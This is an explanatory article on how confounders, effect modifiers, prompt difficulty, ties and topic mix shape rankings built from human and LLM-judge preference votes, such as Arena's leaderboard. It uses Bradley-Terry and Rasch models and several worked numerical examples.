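# Confounding in human and model preference judgements in AI evaluations

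## What does a preference comparison measure, and what can confound it?

A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Evaluators of AI language models collect many such judgements and turn them into rankings, because open-ended requests (a letter, some advice, an explanation of an error message) have no answer key. The judge may be a person or a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge. The best-known ranking by human judges is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that organisations use such rankings to choose which models to deploy, and developers use them to decide which models to invest in.

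A model's place in a ranking depends on the quality of its answers, but it can also depend on which prompts the model happened to receive, who wrote them, who judged the answers, and how long or neatly formatted the answers were. This problem is called confounding. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an imaginary study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Bookshelves don't affect gums, but income and education affect both bookshelf ownership and gum disease, so the association appears every time the study is repeated, however large the sample.

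### How the verdicts come about

A comparison on Arena, which the site calls a "battle", starts when a visitor types a prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The site suggests no topic. It picks two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both until they prefer one. The site names the models only after the vote. The designers chose pairs over marks out of ten because they saw no way to get a crowd of strangers to use the same grading scale. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A model now needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

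Evaluation with an LLM judge also compares answers in pairs, but it uses a fixed set of prompts and a model as the judge. Researchers write or collect the prompts (MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are early examples), have every model answer all of them, and give the judge two answers at a time with instructions on what counts as better. To save money, they often compare each model with a single reference model instead of with all the others. The results don't depend on who visited a website that week, and researchers can add a new model later by having it answer the same prompts. However, the ranking does depend on which prompts they chose and on the biases of one judge.

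### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of the verdicts is the win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons that it wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. Its weakness is that it depends on the model's opponents, so a model compared only with weak ones will have a high win rate.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with unequal opposition by giving each competitor one score, s, and making the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

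P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The log-odds that A wins, ln[P / (1 − P)], equal the gap between the two scores, s(A) − s(B). A gap of zero gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.85 about 70%, and a gap of 2.2 about 90%. Analysts fit the model by logistic regression, which finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Since only gaps matter, they fix one score at zero or make all the scores sum to zero. For display, Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions.

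Gaps in the Bradley-Terry model add up, so it can predict the win rate for a pair that was never compared directly. If A is 0.5 above C and C is 0.4 above B, then A is 0.9 above B, and the model predicts that A will beat B 71% of the time. Every Bradley-Terry leaderboard relies on such indirect comparisons.

One score per model cannot express every pattern of preference. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) addresses cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ordering of the three fits all the verdicts. The regression still returns scores, but they are a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs with more votes. Sargent and colleagues point out that two policies for choosing pairs can therefore produce different rankings of the same models from the same human preferences, however many votes are collected.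 To make all pairs count equally in the target, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site drew that pair. Arena says this keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. The weighting corrects for unequal numbers of votes per pair, but not for pairs that were compared on different kinds of prompt, which the worked example below covers.

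The choice of score affects how models rank. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, ranked 20 models on 32,980 Arena prompts using three scores. These were Bradley-Terry scores, each model's average win rate against all the others (the Borda score), and rank centrality, which scores each model by how much time an imaginary reader would spend on it if they kept switching to preferred models. All three rankings broadly agreed with an earlier published one, though Bradley-Terry agreed least closely. Some models moved up or down depending on the score, but the true order of the models is unknown, so the comparison can't show which score is best.

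Chance error is separate from bias and can be large. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the votes were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model. More votes would narrow that range but would not reduce bias.

### The causal question

Win rates and scores describe the votes that were cast, but leaderboard readers usually want to know which model these judges would prefer, on these prompts, if every pair of models were compared fairly. Statisticians express such questions in terms of potential outcomes. For one prompt and one judge, let Y(A, B) be 1 if the judge would prefer model A's answer to model B's, and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models has its own potential outcome, and a vote reveals only one. With 50 models there are 1,225 pairs, so a judge who votes once leaves 1,224 outcomes unobserved, and the evaluator has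 to infer them from other people's votes on other prompts.

The estimand is the quantity the evaluator is trying to infer. For a preference comparison, stating it means naming the models, the population of prompts, the population of judges and the method of averaging. One estimand is the probability that a random Arena visitor would prefer model A to model B on their own prompt. Another is the probability that a radiologist would prefer A to B on questions about chest scans. A may well win on the first and lose on the second without an error in either result.

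Third variables can affect a preference comparison in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one is at work. A confounder affects both which models get compared and how the comparison turns out. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. If the router sends the hard requests to the larger model, the logs will understate that model's ability, perhaps enough to make it look worse than the smaller one.

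An effect modifier changes the size or direction of one model's advantage over another, whether or not it is related to which models are compared. Topic is an obvious example, since a model may beat another on code and lose to it on poems. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) divides about 140,000 Arena comparisons by ten characteristics of the prompt, such as code, creative writing and domain knowledge, and finds that both the ranking of the models and the certainty of that ranking vary with these characteristics.

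A mediator is a variable that the model affects and that in turn affects the verdict. For example, model A might win partly because it writes longer answers and judges prefer longer answers. Whether evaluators should subtract the effect of length in this case is a separate, disputed question.

Finally, selection determines which comparisons end in a recorded verdict. Frauen and colleagues point out that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or lengthy examples. Similarly, if visitors vote when one answer stands out but close the page when both look much the same, the recorded votes will exaggerate the differences between models. Epidemiologists call this mechanism collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this bias arises when the exposure and the outcome both affect whether a case enters the sample, because an analysis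 of the sample alone can then show an association that the wider population lacks.

### Overlap and random order

Adjusting for any of these variables requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every comparison of interest can occur at every value of the covariates. For each kind of prompt, each pair of models must have some chance of being compared. Sargent and colleagues write this condition as a minimum sampling probability for every pair and call it mild, since the platform controls which pairs are sampled. However, Arena's design violates the condition for pairs of unreleased models, because it requires at least one publicly available model in every battle. Any comparison of two unreleased models' ratings therefore relies on battles involving other models.

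Overlap can also nearly fail by chance. If two models could be compared on Finnish legal questions but have been compared only twice, those two votes have to represent the whole class of prompts. In their work on nonparametric ranking, Frauen and colleagues list lack of overlap as a key practical limitation, because estimators that divide by very small selection probabilities become unstable. Clipping or trimming the extreme weights makes the estimators more stable but doesn't supply the missing votes.

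When the evaluator controls an assignment, randomising it removes the need to adjust for it. The order of the two answers is the clearest example. Some judges, human or model, favour an answer because of its place on the page. Frauen and colleagues represent this by adding a term b to the Bradley-Terry gap, which raises the log-odds that the judge picks the answer in the favoured place. Choosing the order by a fair coin flip gives each model that advantage half the time, so neither gains from it on average.

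Randomising the order of the answers does not remove position bias. Suppose the gap between A and B is 0.85, which by itself would give A 70% of the votes, and the position effect is b = 1. A then wins 86% of the comparisons in which it has the favoured position and 46% of the others, or 66% overall. The better model still leads, and two equal models would still each get 50%, but the margin is smaller. With an LLM judge, evaluators can balance the positions exactly by submitting every pair in both orders. Randomisation cannot balance out a judge's preference for long answers or for its own prose, both of which *Causal Methods* lists among judge biases, because length and authorship come with the model and the evaluator cannot assign them separately.

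### A reversal through a common opponent

Suppose that models A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with a third model, C, 1,000 times. A has a higher win rate against C than B does on both easy and hard prompts. But most of A's comparisons with C used hard prompts, while most of B's used easy ones.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
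| A against C | 80 wins in 100 (80%) | 360 wins in 900 (40%) | 440 wins in 1,000 (44%) |
| B against C | 630 wins in 900 (70%) | 30 wins in 100 (30%) | 660 wins in 1,000 (66%) |

When the results are pooled, B looks better by 22 percentage points, 66% to 44%. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Each pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates on easy and hard prompts. For A, easy prompts have a weight of 0.1 and hard prompts 0.9, while for B the weights are swapped. The gap is therefore mostly due to B having easier prompts.

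A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes has the same error. A's log-odds against C are ln(0.44/0.56), or −0.24, and B's are ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66. B's advantage is therefore 0.90, so the model predicts that B would beat A 71% of the time. Within each group, the same calculation predicts that A would beat B on 63% of easy prompts and 61% of hard ones.

Direct comparisons on shared prompts cannot reverse like this. Let w be the share of easy prompts among the comparisons between A and B. A's pooled win rate over B is

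w × (A's rate on easy prompts) + (1 − w) × (A's rate on hard prompts).

The pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so if those are 63% and 61%, it lies between 61% and 63% for any w. A model that wins more than half of the comparisons in every group therefore wins more than half overall. Pairing guarantees this because both models get the same prompt in each comparison and so face the same mix of prompts.

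A leaderboard, however, blends direct and indirect evidence. Suppose that A and B are then compared directly, and A wins 62% of the time. If the regression counts every vote equally, B still ranks above A until the two have been compared about 917 times, because the 2,000 lopsided comparisons with C outweigh the direct record. Giving each pair equal weight, as Arena's method does, moves A ahead, but with a predicted win rate over B of just under 51%, compared with 62% in the direct record. These weights correct for how often each pair was compared, but not for which prompts were used. Correcting for that requires stratifying or weighting by prompt.

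Medical statisticians met this problem earlier in network meta-analysis, which can compare drugs B and C by combining trials of each against drug A. Jansen and Naci (2013), in *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?*, describe a case in which 30% of patients have severe disease in one set of trials and 70% in the other. If severity changes how well the drugs work, the comparison of B with C is biased even though every trial is properly randomised. They add that in a network of randomised trials, this bias can come only from effect modifiers, not from variables that shift everyone's outcome alike. Similarly, a hard prompt that makes both answers equally worse doesn't change the verdict. Difficulty causes bias in the example because it lowers A's win rate against C from 80% to 40%.

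Jansen and Naci also note that when a pair has both direct and indirect evidence, an analyst can compute the two estimates separately and check whether they agree. When there is no direct evidence, as for two unreleased models on Arena, the analyst can only compare the kinds of prompt on which each model faced the common opponents.

### When the prompt is only an effect modifier

In applying the causal scheme to evaluation, *Causal Methods* treats the prompt as the confounder, the model as the treatment and the verdict as the outcome. The target is then the average outcome if one model had received all the prompts, or the difference between two such averages. Frauen and colleagues distinguish identifiability from estimation. The target is identifiable if unlimited data could reveal it under stated assumptions, while estimation means calculating it from the data available. Their example of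 a failure of identifiability is an evaluation that relies solely on a judge biased towards long answers, with no human verdicts for comparison. Judging more examples then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The paper sets out a research programme and does not measure how large any of these biases are in practice.

The scheme fits router logs, where the prompt does determine which model answers. But calling the prompt a "confounder" is too strong for preference evaluations in general. If every model answers every prompt in a fixed set, or if a website picks the pair of models without regard to what the visitor typed, the prompt has no influence on which models are compared. It can still change which model wins, but that makes it only an effect modifier. Frauen and colleagues come close to this distinction when they trace the bias to prompts that are "not assigned uniformly",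 but they do not draw it.

Overlooking a confounder gives an evaluator a wrong answer to the question asked, whereas overlooking an effect modifier gives a correct answer for one mix of prompts that someone may wrongly apply to another. If A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of poems, A wins 55% of an even mix and 46% of a mix with one coding prompt in five. The same variable can be both a confounder and an effect modifier in one set of votes, depending on the comparison. Prompt difficulty only modifies the result among Arena pairs drawn at random in the same week, but it confounds an indirect comparison of A with B through C if A happened to be compared with C in a month of harder prompts.

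## How does prompt difficulty affect which model wins?

The effect of difficulty is easiest to work out for prompts that have a right answer. Suppose that the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one and calls a tie when both models are right or both are wrong. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for use in testing, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Applied to language models, it makes the chance that model i answers a prompt correctly

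P(i is right) = σ(θi − b)

where θi is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses. A model has a 50% chance on a prompt whose difficulty equals its ability. The Rasch model is the simplest member of a family called item response theory (IRT).

### Why difficulty cancels out

Model i wins if it is right and model j is wrong. Assume that, once the abilities and the difficulty are fixed, one model's success doesn't change the other's chances. Then

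P(only i is right) / P(only j is right) = [σ(θi − b) × (1 − σ(θj − b))] / [σ(θj − b) × (1 − σ(θi − b))]

Because σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) = exp(x), the right-hand side equals exp(θi − b) / exp(θj − b) = exp(θi − θj), so the difficulty b cancels. Among decisive prompts (those that exactly one model gets right), i wins with probability σ(θi − θj), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with abilities as the scores. A weakness that both models share to the same degree also cancels, since it works like extra difficulty for both.

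The table shows the result for θi = 1 and θj = 0.

| Difficulty b | i is right | j is right | Decisive prompts | i's share of decisive prompts | i's win rate, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 95% | 6% | 73% | 51% |
| −1 | 88% | 73% | 32% | 73% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 53% | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 6% | 73% | 51% |

Model i wins 73% of the prompts that don't end in a tie, whatever their difficulty, but its overall win rate ranges from 51% to 62% because the number of ties changes with difficulty. Very easy prompts produce ties because both models succeed, and very hard ones because both fail. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these win rates would estimate the gap between the two models as 0.06 at difficulty b = −3 and 0.50 at b = 0.5, although the true gap is 1.

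If every pair of models gets the same mix of prompts, ties shrink the gaps between models but leave the better one ahead. Ties can reverse the order when two models are compared indirectly, through a third model and on different prompts. Suppose models A, B and C have abilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and each tie counts as half a win. If A meets C only on prompts of difficulty b = −3, its win rate is 51%. If B meets C only on prompts with b = 0.5, its win rate is 56%, so B appears better than A. Dropping the ties restores the right order, with 73% for A and 62% for B, but discards 94% of the comparisons between A and C.

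### How scoring methods treat ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no third outcome, so analysts have to decide what to do with ties. Besides the usual half-win rule, Huang and colleagues use the Davidson model, which gives ties a probability of their own. In that model, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportions

exp(si) : exp(sj) : ν × exp((si + sj) / 2)

where si and sj are the two scores and ν sets how common ties are. Ties become rarer as the scores move apart. Among decisive comparisons, i still wins with probability σ(si − sj).

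The Rasch calculation above is a Davidson model in which ν depends on the prompt. If m is the average ability of the two models, then ν = exp(b − m) + exp(m − b). ν is lowest, at 2, when the difficulty is midway between the two abilities, and it is about 33 for the prompts with b = −3 in the table. A Davidson model with a single ν for the whole dataset cannot represent this variation. If one pair of models ties often because it received easy prompts, fitting this model will move their scores closer together to partly account for those ties.

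### What draws on Arena mean

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether draws come from equally good models or from easy prompts, using three sets of votes from Arena. The largest set has 106,000 battles between 55 text models, and the others cover search agents and models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set are draws.

In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues used rating systems that update after every battle, such as Elo, the system used in chess. A draw normally moves the two ratings closer together. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They did this once with all the results and once skipping the update after a draw. Skipping draws raised prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though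 they still had to predict battles that ended in draws. For an online version of Bradley-Terry on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not improve accuracy. The improvement from skipping draws is small, but it shows that moving two ratings closer together after a draw makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

For the second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated the prompts of 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more common for prompts rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and for those rated 0 for subjectivity (risk ratio 1.35). If 35% of other battles were draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that 48% of battles with the easiest prompts were draws. At the other ratings, the ratio did not differ significantly from 1, except that the most subjective prompts had fewer draws. Tang and colleagues report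 the two ratios separately, so both ratios may partly reflect the same prompts. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is both very easy and very objective.

This result fits the Rasch calculation for easy prompts, though the effect is much weaker than in the table. It does not fit for hard prompts, where the calculation also predicts many ties but the votes show no excess of them. Perhaps few Arena prompts are too hard for both models, or perhaps voters who see two wrong answers still vote for one.

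Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between two models' ratings hardly predicts draws. The risk ratio for a draw fell only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, to between 0.89 and 0.96. They take this as further evidence that draws don't indicate equal ability. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Rasch model predicts something similar. On a prompt of middling difficulty, two equal models tie 50% of the time and two models whose abilities differ by 1 tie 47% of the time, a ratio of 0.94. Draws would therefore be a poor guide to the gap between two models even if ability decided every answer.

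### When difficulty does not cancel out

The cancellation depends on all prompts separating strong models from weak ones equally well. IRT relaxes this assumption by giving each prompt a discrimination, a, so that the chance of a right answer is σ(a(θi − b)). By the same steps as before, model i's share of the decisive prompts is σ(a(θi − θj)), which depends on discrimination but not difficulty. With an ability gap of 1, the better model wins 57% of decisive prompts when a = 0.3 and 88% when a = 2. If harder prompts tend to discriminate better, the better model's lead will grow with difficulty.

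Discrimination can widen or narrow a lead but can't reverse it as long as *a* is positive. This matters for interpreting *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), in which Sun, Yu and colleagues study tests with answer keys. They point out that an average score weights each level of difficulty by the number of questions at that level, so a test with mostly easy questions can show two models as nearly tied when they differ a lot on hard ones. They also prove that if the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, the test misstates the gap by at most L × W. Here W is the average distance that the test's questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix of difficulties the evaluator cares about.

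For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues put W at 0.164 relative to an even spread of difficulty. With L = 0.5, the measured gap between two models could be wrong by up to 8 percentage points, so a true gap larger than that could not change sign. W was at least 0.10 in 10 of the 25 tests they examined. The ranking can reverse only if one model is better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. That can't happen in the Rasch model, which they use to estimate difficulty, or in its extension that adds a discrimination parameter. A reversal therefore suggests that the models differ in more than one kind of ability.

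Judges who make more mistakes on hard prompts also undo the cancellation. If a judge reverses a share e of the decisive verdicts, the better model's share becomes

(1 − e) × σ(θi − θj) + e × (1 − σ(θi − θj))

If the judge's error rate e is 0.3, the 73% in the table falls to 59%, and the gap that a Bradley-Terry model would infer falls from 1 to 0.37. If e is 0.05, the share falls only to 71%. A judge who errs on 5% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones will therefore make the models look closer on the hard prompts than they are. This counteracts the effect of discrimination, so a lead that stays the same across difficulty levels may be the sum of two opposite effects.

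*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fits an item response theory (IRT) model to the grades that 17 language models gave to short student answers. The IRT model estimates each grader's ability and how difficult each answer is to grade. The graders differed widely in ability. The difficulty estimates were less stable than the ability estimates when recomputed on half of the data.

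People and LLM judges also have difficulty with different kinds of judgement. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares the two on summaries. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was relatively harder for the LLM judges, while assessing whether it was coherent was relatively harder for people. Replacing human judges with a model can thus change which prompts have the most judging errors, even if the two agree moderately well overall.

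Random errors only shrink a model's lead, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Errors that favour one model can reverse the lead, for example if an LLM judge relies on its own answers when it cannot solve the prompt. Ties can also reverse a lead. Suppose the judge has to choose a winner even when both answers are right or both are wrong, and in those cases picks model j's answer 60% of the time because it prefers j's style. Model i, the better model in the table, then wins 58% of the comparisons at b = 0.5 but only 42% at b = −3, where the prompts are easy and style decides most of the verdicts.

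### Difficult prompts and close answers

People who write about LLM judges often call a comparison difficult when the two answers are nearly equally good. This is separate from the difficulty of the prompt. Two replies to "hello" are hard to rank even though the prompt is easy, and two failed attempts at a research-level proof may be hard to rank too. If one model solves a puzzle and the other doesn't, the comparison is easy, at least for a judge who can check the solution.

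In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) examine how much close comparisons affect a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood (the measure of fit that the regression maximises) by the gap between the two texts' scores. Reversing a verdict on two nearly equal texts therefore barely changes the fit, because the model gives each a nearly even chance of winning, while a reversal on two very unequal texts changes the fit considerably and pushes the scores the wrong way. Brocai and Becker simulated judges who all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time but erred on different pairs. The judges whose errors fell mostly on pairs with large gaps produced much worse rankings.

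They then tested six small LLM judges on 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, which human raters had marked from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same text both times. The quality of a ranking is its rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows results for three of the judges on the reading passages.

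| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on most pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. The pairs on which its verdict changed counted as ties, and the remaining verdicts were enough to rank the texts. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with ranking quality. The correlations for consistency on all pairs (0.56) and on the closest pairs (0.25) were not statistically significant.

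With only twelve points from six judges, the correlation of 0.56 could reflect a real relationship that the sample is too small to confirm. The texts were also school passages and essays instead of answers from language models, because Brocai and Becker needed a human rating for each text. They expect close pairs to matter more on leaderboards where the best models perform almost equally. Consistency on distant pairs would do little there to help a reader who wants to know which of the top two models is better.

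Their result is compatible with the one on draws because the two studies measured different things. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between two models' overall ratings, which is a poor guide to how much their answers to a particular prompt will differ, since a strong and a weak model can greet a user equally well. Brocai and Becker measured the distance between the two answers themselves, which are what the judge sees. They conclude that test designers should choose prompts that spread the answers out, because answers are close both when every model handles a prompt well and when every model fails it. In the Rasch calculation, the most decisive prompts are those whose difficulty lies midway between the two models' abilities.

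### Arena's hard prompts

Arena began publishing a separate ranking for hard prompts in May 2024. To select them, according to Li, Chiang and Dunlap in *Hard Prompts*, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets, and the category contains prompts that score at least 6, about 20% of the total. "Hello" scores 0 and "what is cake" scores 1, while a request for a home-made nutrient solution for lettuce, with exact amounts, scores 6. Visitors' votes, not the labelling model, still decide which model wins.

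The ranking changed noticeably on hard prompts. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but fell well behind it on hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, had earlier found in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) that Llama 3's win rate against the strongest models dropped quickly as prompts met more of the criteria for difficulty.

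Ties alone can't explain these shifts, because they would shrink or widen all the gaps together, and these shifts are specific to particular models. But the hardness score measures more than difficulty. Most of its criteria describe technical requests, so prompts in the category differ in topic as well as difficulty. The score also doesn't depend on whether models fail, so a prompt can meet six criteria and still be routine for a current model. A short trick question that many models get wrong could score only 1 or 2.

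Rankings can also change on Arena's newer category of expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models on general prompts and on the hardest prompts from expert users, with votes up to December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general prompts (1460 and 1465), but Opus 4.5 led by 105 points on expert prompts (1545 to 1440). Arena scores use the same scale as chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 105-point lead implies a win rate of about 65%. Compared with their scores on general prompts, models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts, while other models scored a median of 9 points lower.

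LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but both the prompts and the voters differ in this category, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Experts may write prompts that discriminate better between models, or they may make fewer mistakes in judging the answers. In the formulas above, a higher a and a lower e have the same effect on the better model's share. Separating them would require experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same answers.

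### Ways to measure difficulty

To adjust a ranking for difficulty, an evaluator needs a difficulty score for each prompt. The cheapest way to get one is to ask a language model for a rating, as Tang and colleagues did. Evaluators can check such ratings against medical exams, because thousands of candidates have answered the questions. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, asked 12 models to rate questions from the American licensing exams for doctors and for physician assistants on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings from the best model, Claude Opus 5, had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the questions' difficulty for candidates. The three GPT-5.6 models rarely rated a question as very hard, and none of them rated a question in the doctors' exam above 68. When the models received written guidance drawn from questions of known difficulty,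 they used more of the scale, but the five commercial models ranked the questions less accurately, some slightly and others clearly.

Asking a model which of two questions is harder works somewhat better than asking it to rate each question's difficulty. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the same three researchers had Gemma 4 31B compare pairs of questions and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its choices. The resulting difficulty estimates had correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 with the candidates' results, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for Gemma's direct ratings. Most models came within about 5% of their best result after 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

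Difficulty ratings can also be systematically too high or too low. *QuantumBench* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-5 rated quantum science questions as harder than human experts did, possibly because long descriptions and many equations made elementary problems look advanced. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which studies Brazil's national school-leaving exam, recommends models for a first screening of questions but calls them "not yet reliable oracles of difficulty".

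Pass rates measure difficulty without relying on opinion, by counting how many models answer a question correctly. Sun and colleagues object that a raw failure rate ignores how capable the failing models are, so they estimate difficulty with item response theory (IRT) instead. Most of their tests used 12 models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts per question. Their objection matters most when different models have answered different questions. If every model has answered every question equally often, the Rasch model, a simple IRT model, ranks the questions in the same order as the raw failure rate. A more basic limitation is that calculating a pass rate requires an answer key, which most Arena prompts don't have.

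Human experts' difficulty ratings are slow to collect, and they measure what is hard for people. *RIDE* (2025) compares a standard human difficulty scale for competition mathematics with language models' results. The human ratings had a rank correlation of −0.52 with the models' average accuracy and 0.34 with difficulty estimated by item response theory (IRT) from 35 models' responses. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds an even weaker relationship on most of the datasets it examines. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the usual human measures were mostly uncorrelated or negatively correlated with difficulty for models.

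Human difficulty and model difficulty differ in both directions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) argues that a model that solves a question easily may not identify what makes it hard for a student. An evaluator who wants to know whether two models faced equally demanding prompts needs to measure how hard the prompts are for models. Human difficulty is the right measure for other purposes, such as reporting how models perform on the questions that students find hardest.

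A prompt's difficulty for models has to be measured from models' results, which is circular if those same results are being evaluated. For example, two equally able models, A and B, might each answer half of the prompts correctly, independently of each other. If the evaluator defines hard prompts as the ones A got wrong, A cannot win any of them. B answers half of them correctly and ties on the rest, for a win rate of 75%, counting ties as half a win. On the "easy" prompts, A's win rate is 75%. The evaluator would report that B is better on hard prompts and A is better on easy ones, even though the models are equally able and the whole pattern comes from the definition of difficulty.

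Averaging over many models weakens this effect because one model's failure then has little influence. But averaging doesn't help if the models share weaknesses. Suppose most of them come from one developer and do badly on questions about dates. Those questions will count as hard, and a model from another developer will seem to excel at hard questions when it just doesn't share that weakness. Running each model again removes lucky and unlucky guesses but not these lasting weaknesses.

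A safer method is to estimate difficulty from models that are not in the comparison, ideally from several developers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* gives this some support, since accuracy also fell steadily with estimated difficulty for models not used in the estimates. For prompts without an answer key, the main alternative is a difficulty rating from someone who sees only the prompt. A rater who also sees the answers may call a prompt hard because a model answered it badly, which makes the method circular again. Even ratings based on the prompt alone are imprecise, so prompts with the same rating will still differ in difficulty. These differences matter most when difficulty also determines which model answers, as when a router sends hard prompts to larger models.

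## How much does a ranking depend on the mix of topics?

Besides difficulty, prompts differ in topic and language, which are both effect modifiers. An overall score averages over topics, weighting each by its share of the prompts that visitors happened to type.

Suppose an evaluator compares models A, B and C with the same reference model on two topics, code and writing. The table gives each model's win rate on each topic and on three mixes of the two.

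| | Code | Writing | 30% code | 45% code | 60% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| C | 40% | 65% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 50.0% |

C leads when code makes up less than 40% of the prompts, B leads between 40% and 50%, and A leads above 50%. The votes contain no error in any of these cases.

### What Arena's visitors ask about

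*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the mix of topics in a public Arena release of 135,634 votes on 53 models that visitors cast between April and July 2025. GPT-5 mini wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts would be grouped by what they asked for rather than by shared words. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) sorted these into 400 clusters. GPT-5.2 then proposed broader categories, which the researchers corrected by hand, adding 10% of the higher-level categories and moving 13% of the clusters. This gave 8 broad topics, 53 narrower categories and the 400 clusters. Using 400 clusters was a compromise, because smaller clusters describe the prompts more exactly but contain too few votes to tell models apart.

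About 30% of the prompts are about software development or AI. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that developers and AI practitioners are over-represented compared with the wider public. Some prompts also recur because they are popular tests. Visitors asked 205 times, with only small changes of wording, how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry".

More than 1,000 prompts are only a greeting. The answers to these are often nearly identical, yet visitors chose a winner in 79% of cases. Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary and as adding noise to the ranking. The noise can't be large, since greetings are under 1% of the votes. If 1% of the votes between two models were coin flips, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 69.8%. Greetings ended in a tie 21% of the time, compared with 27.5% for all votes in the release, whereas Tang and colleagues found that the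 easiest prompts had more draws than others. Perhaps someone who types only "hi" is trying out the site and clicks on a winner to see what happens.

### How the order changes between topics

Within each of the 53 categories, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate, excluding ties, and compared that ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web front ends (0.70) and simple factual queries (0.76).

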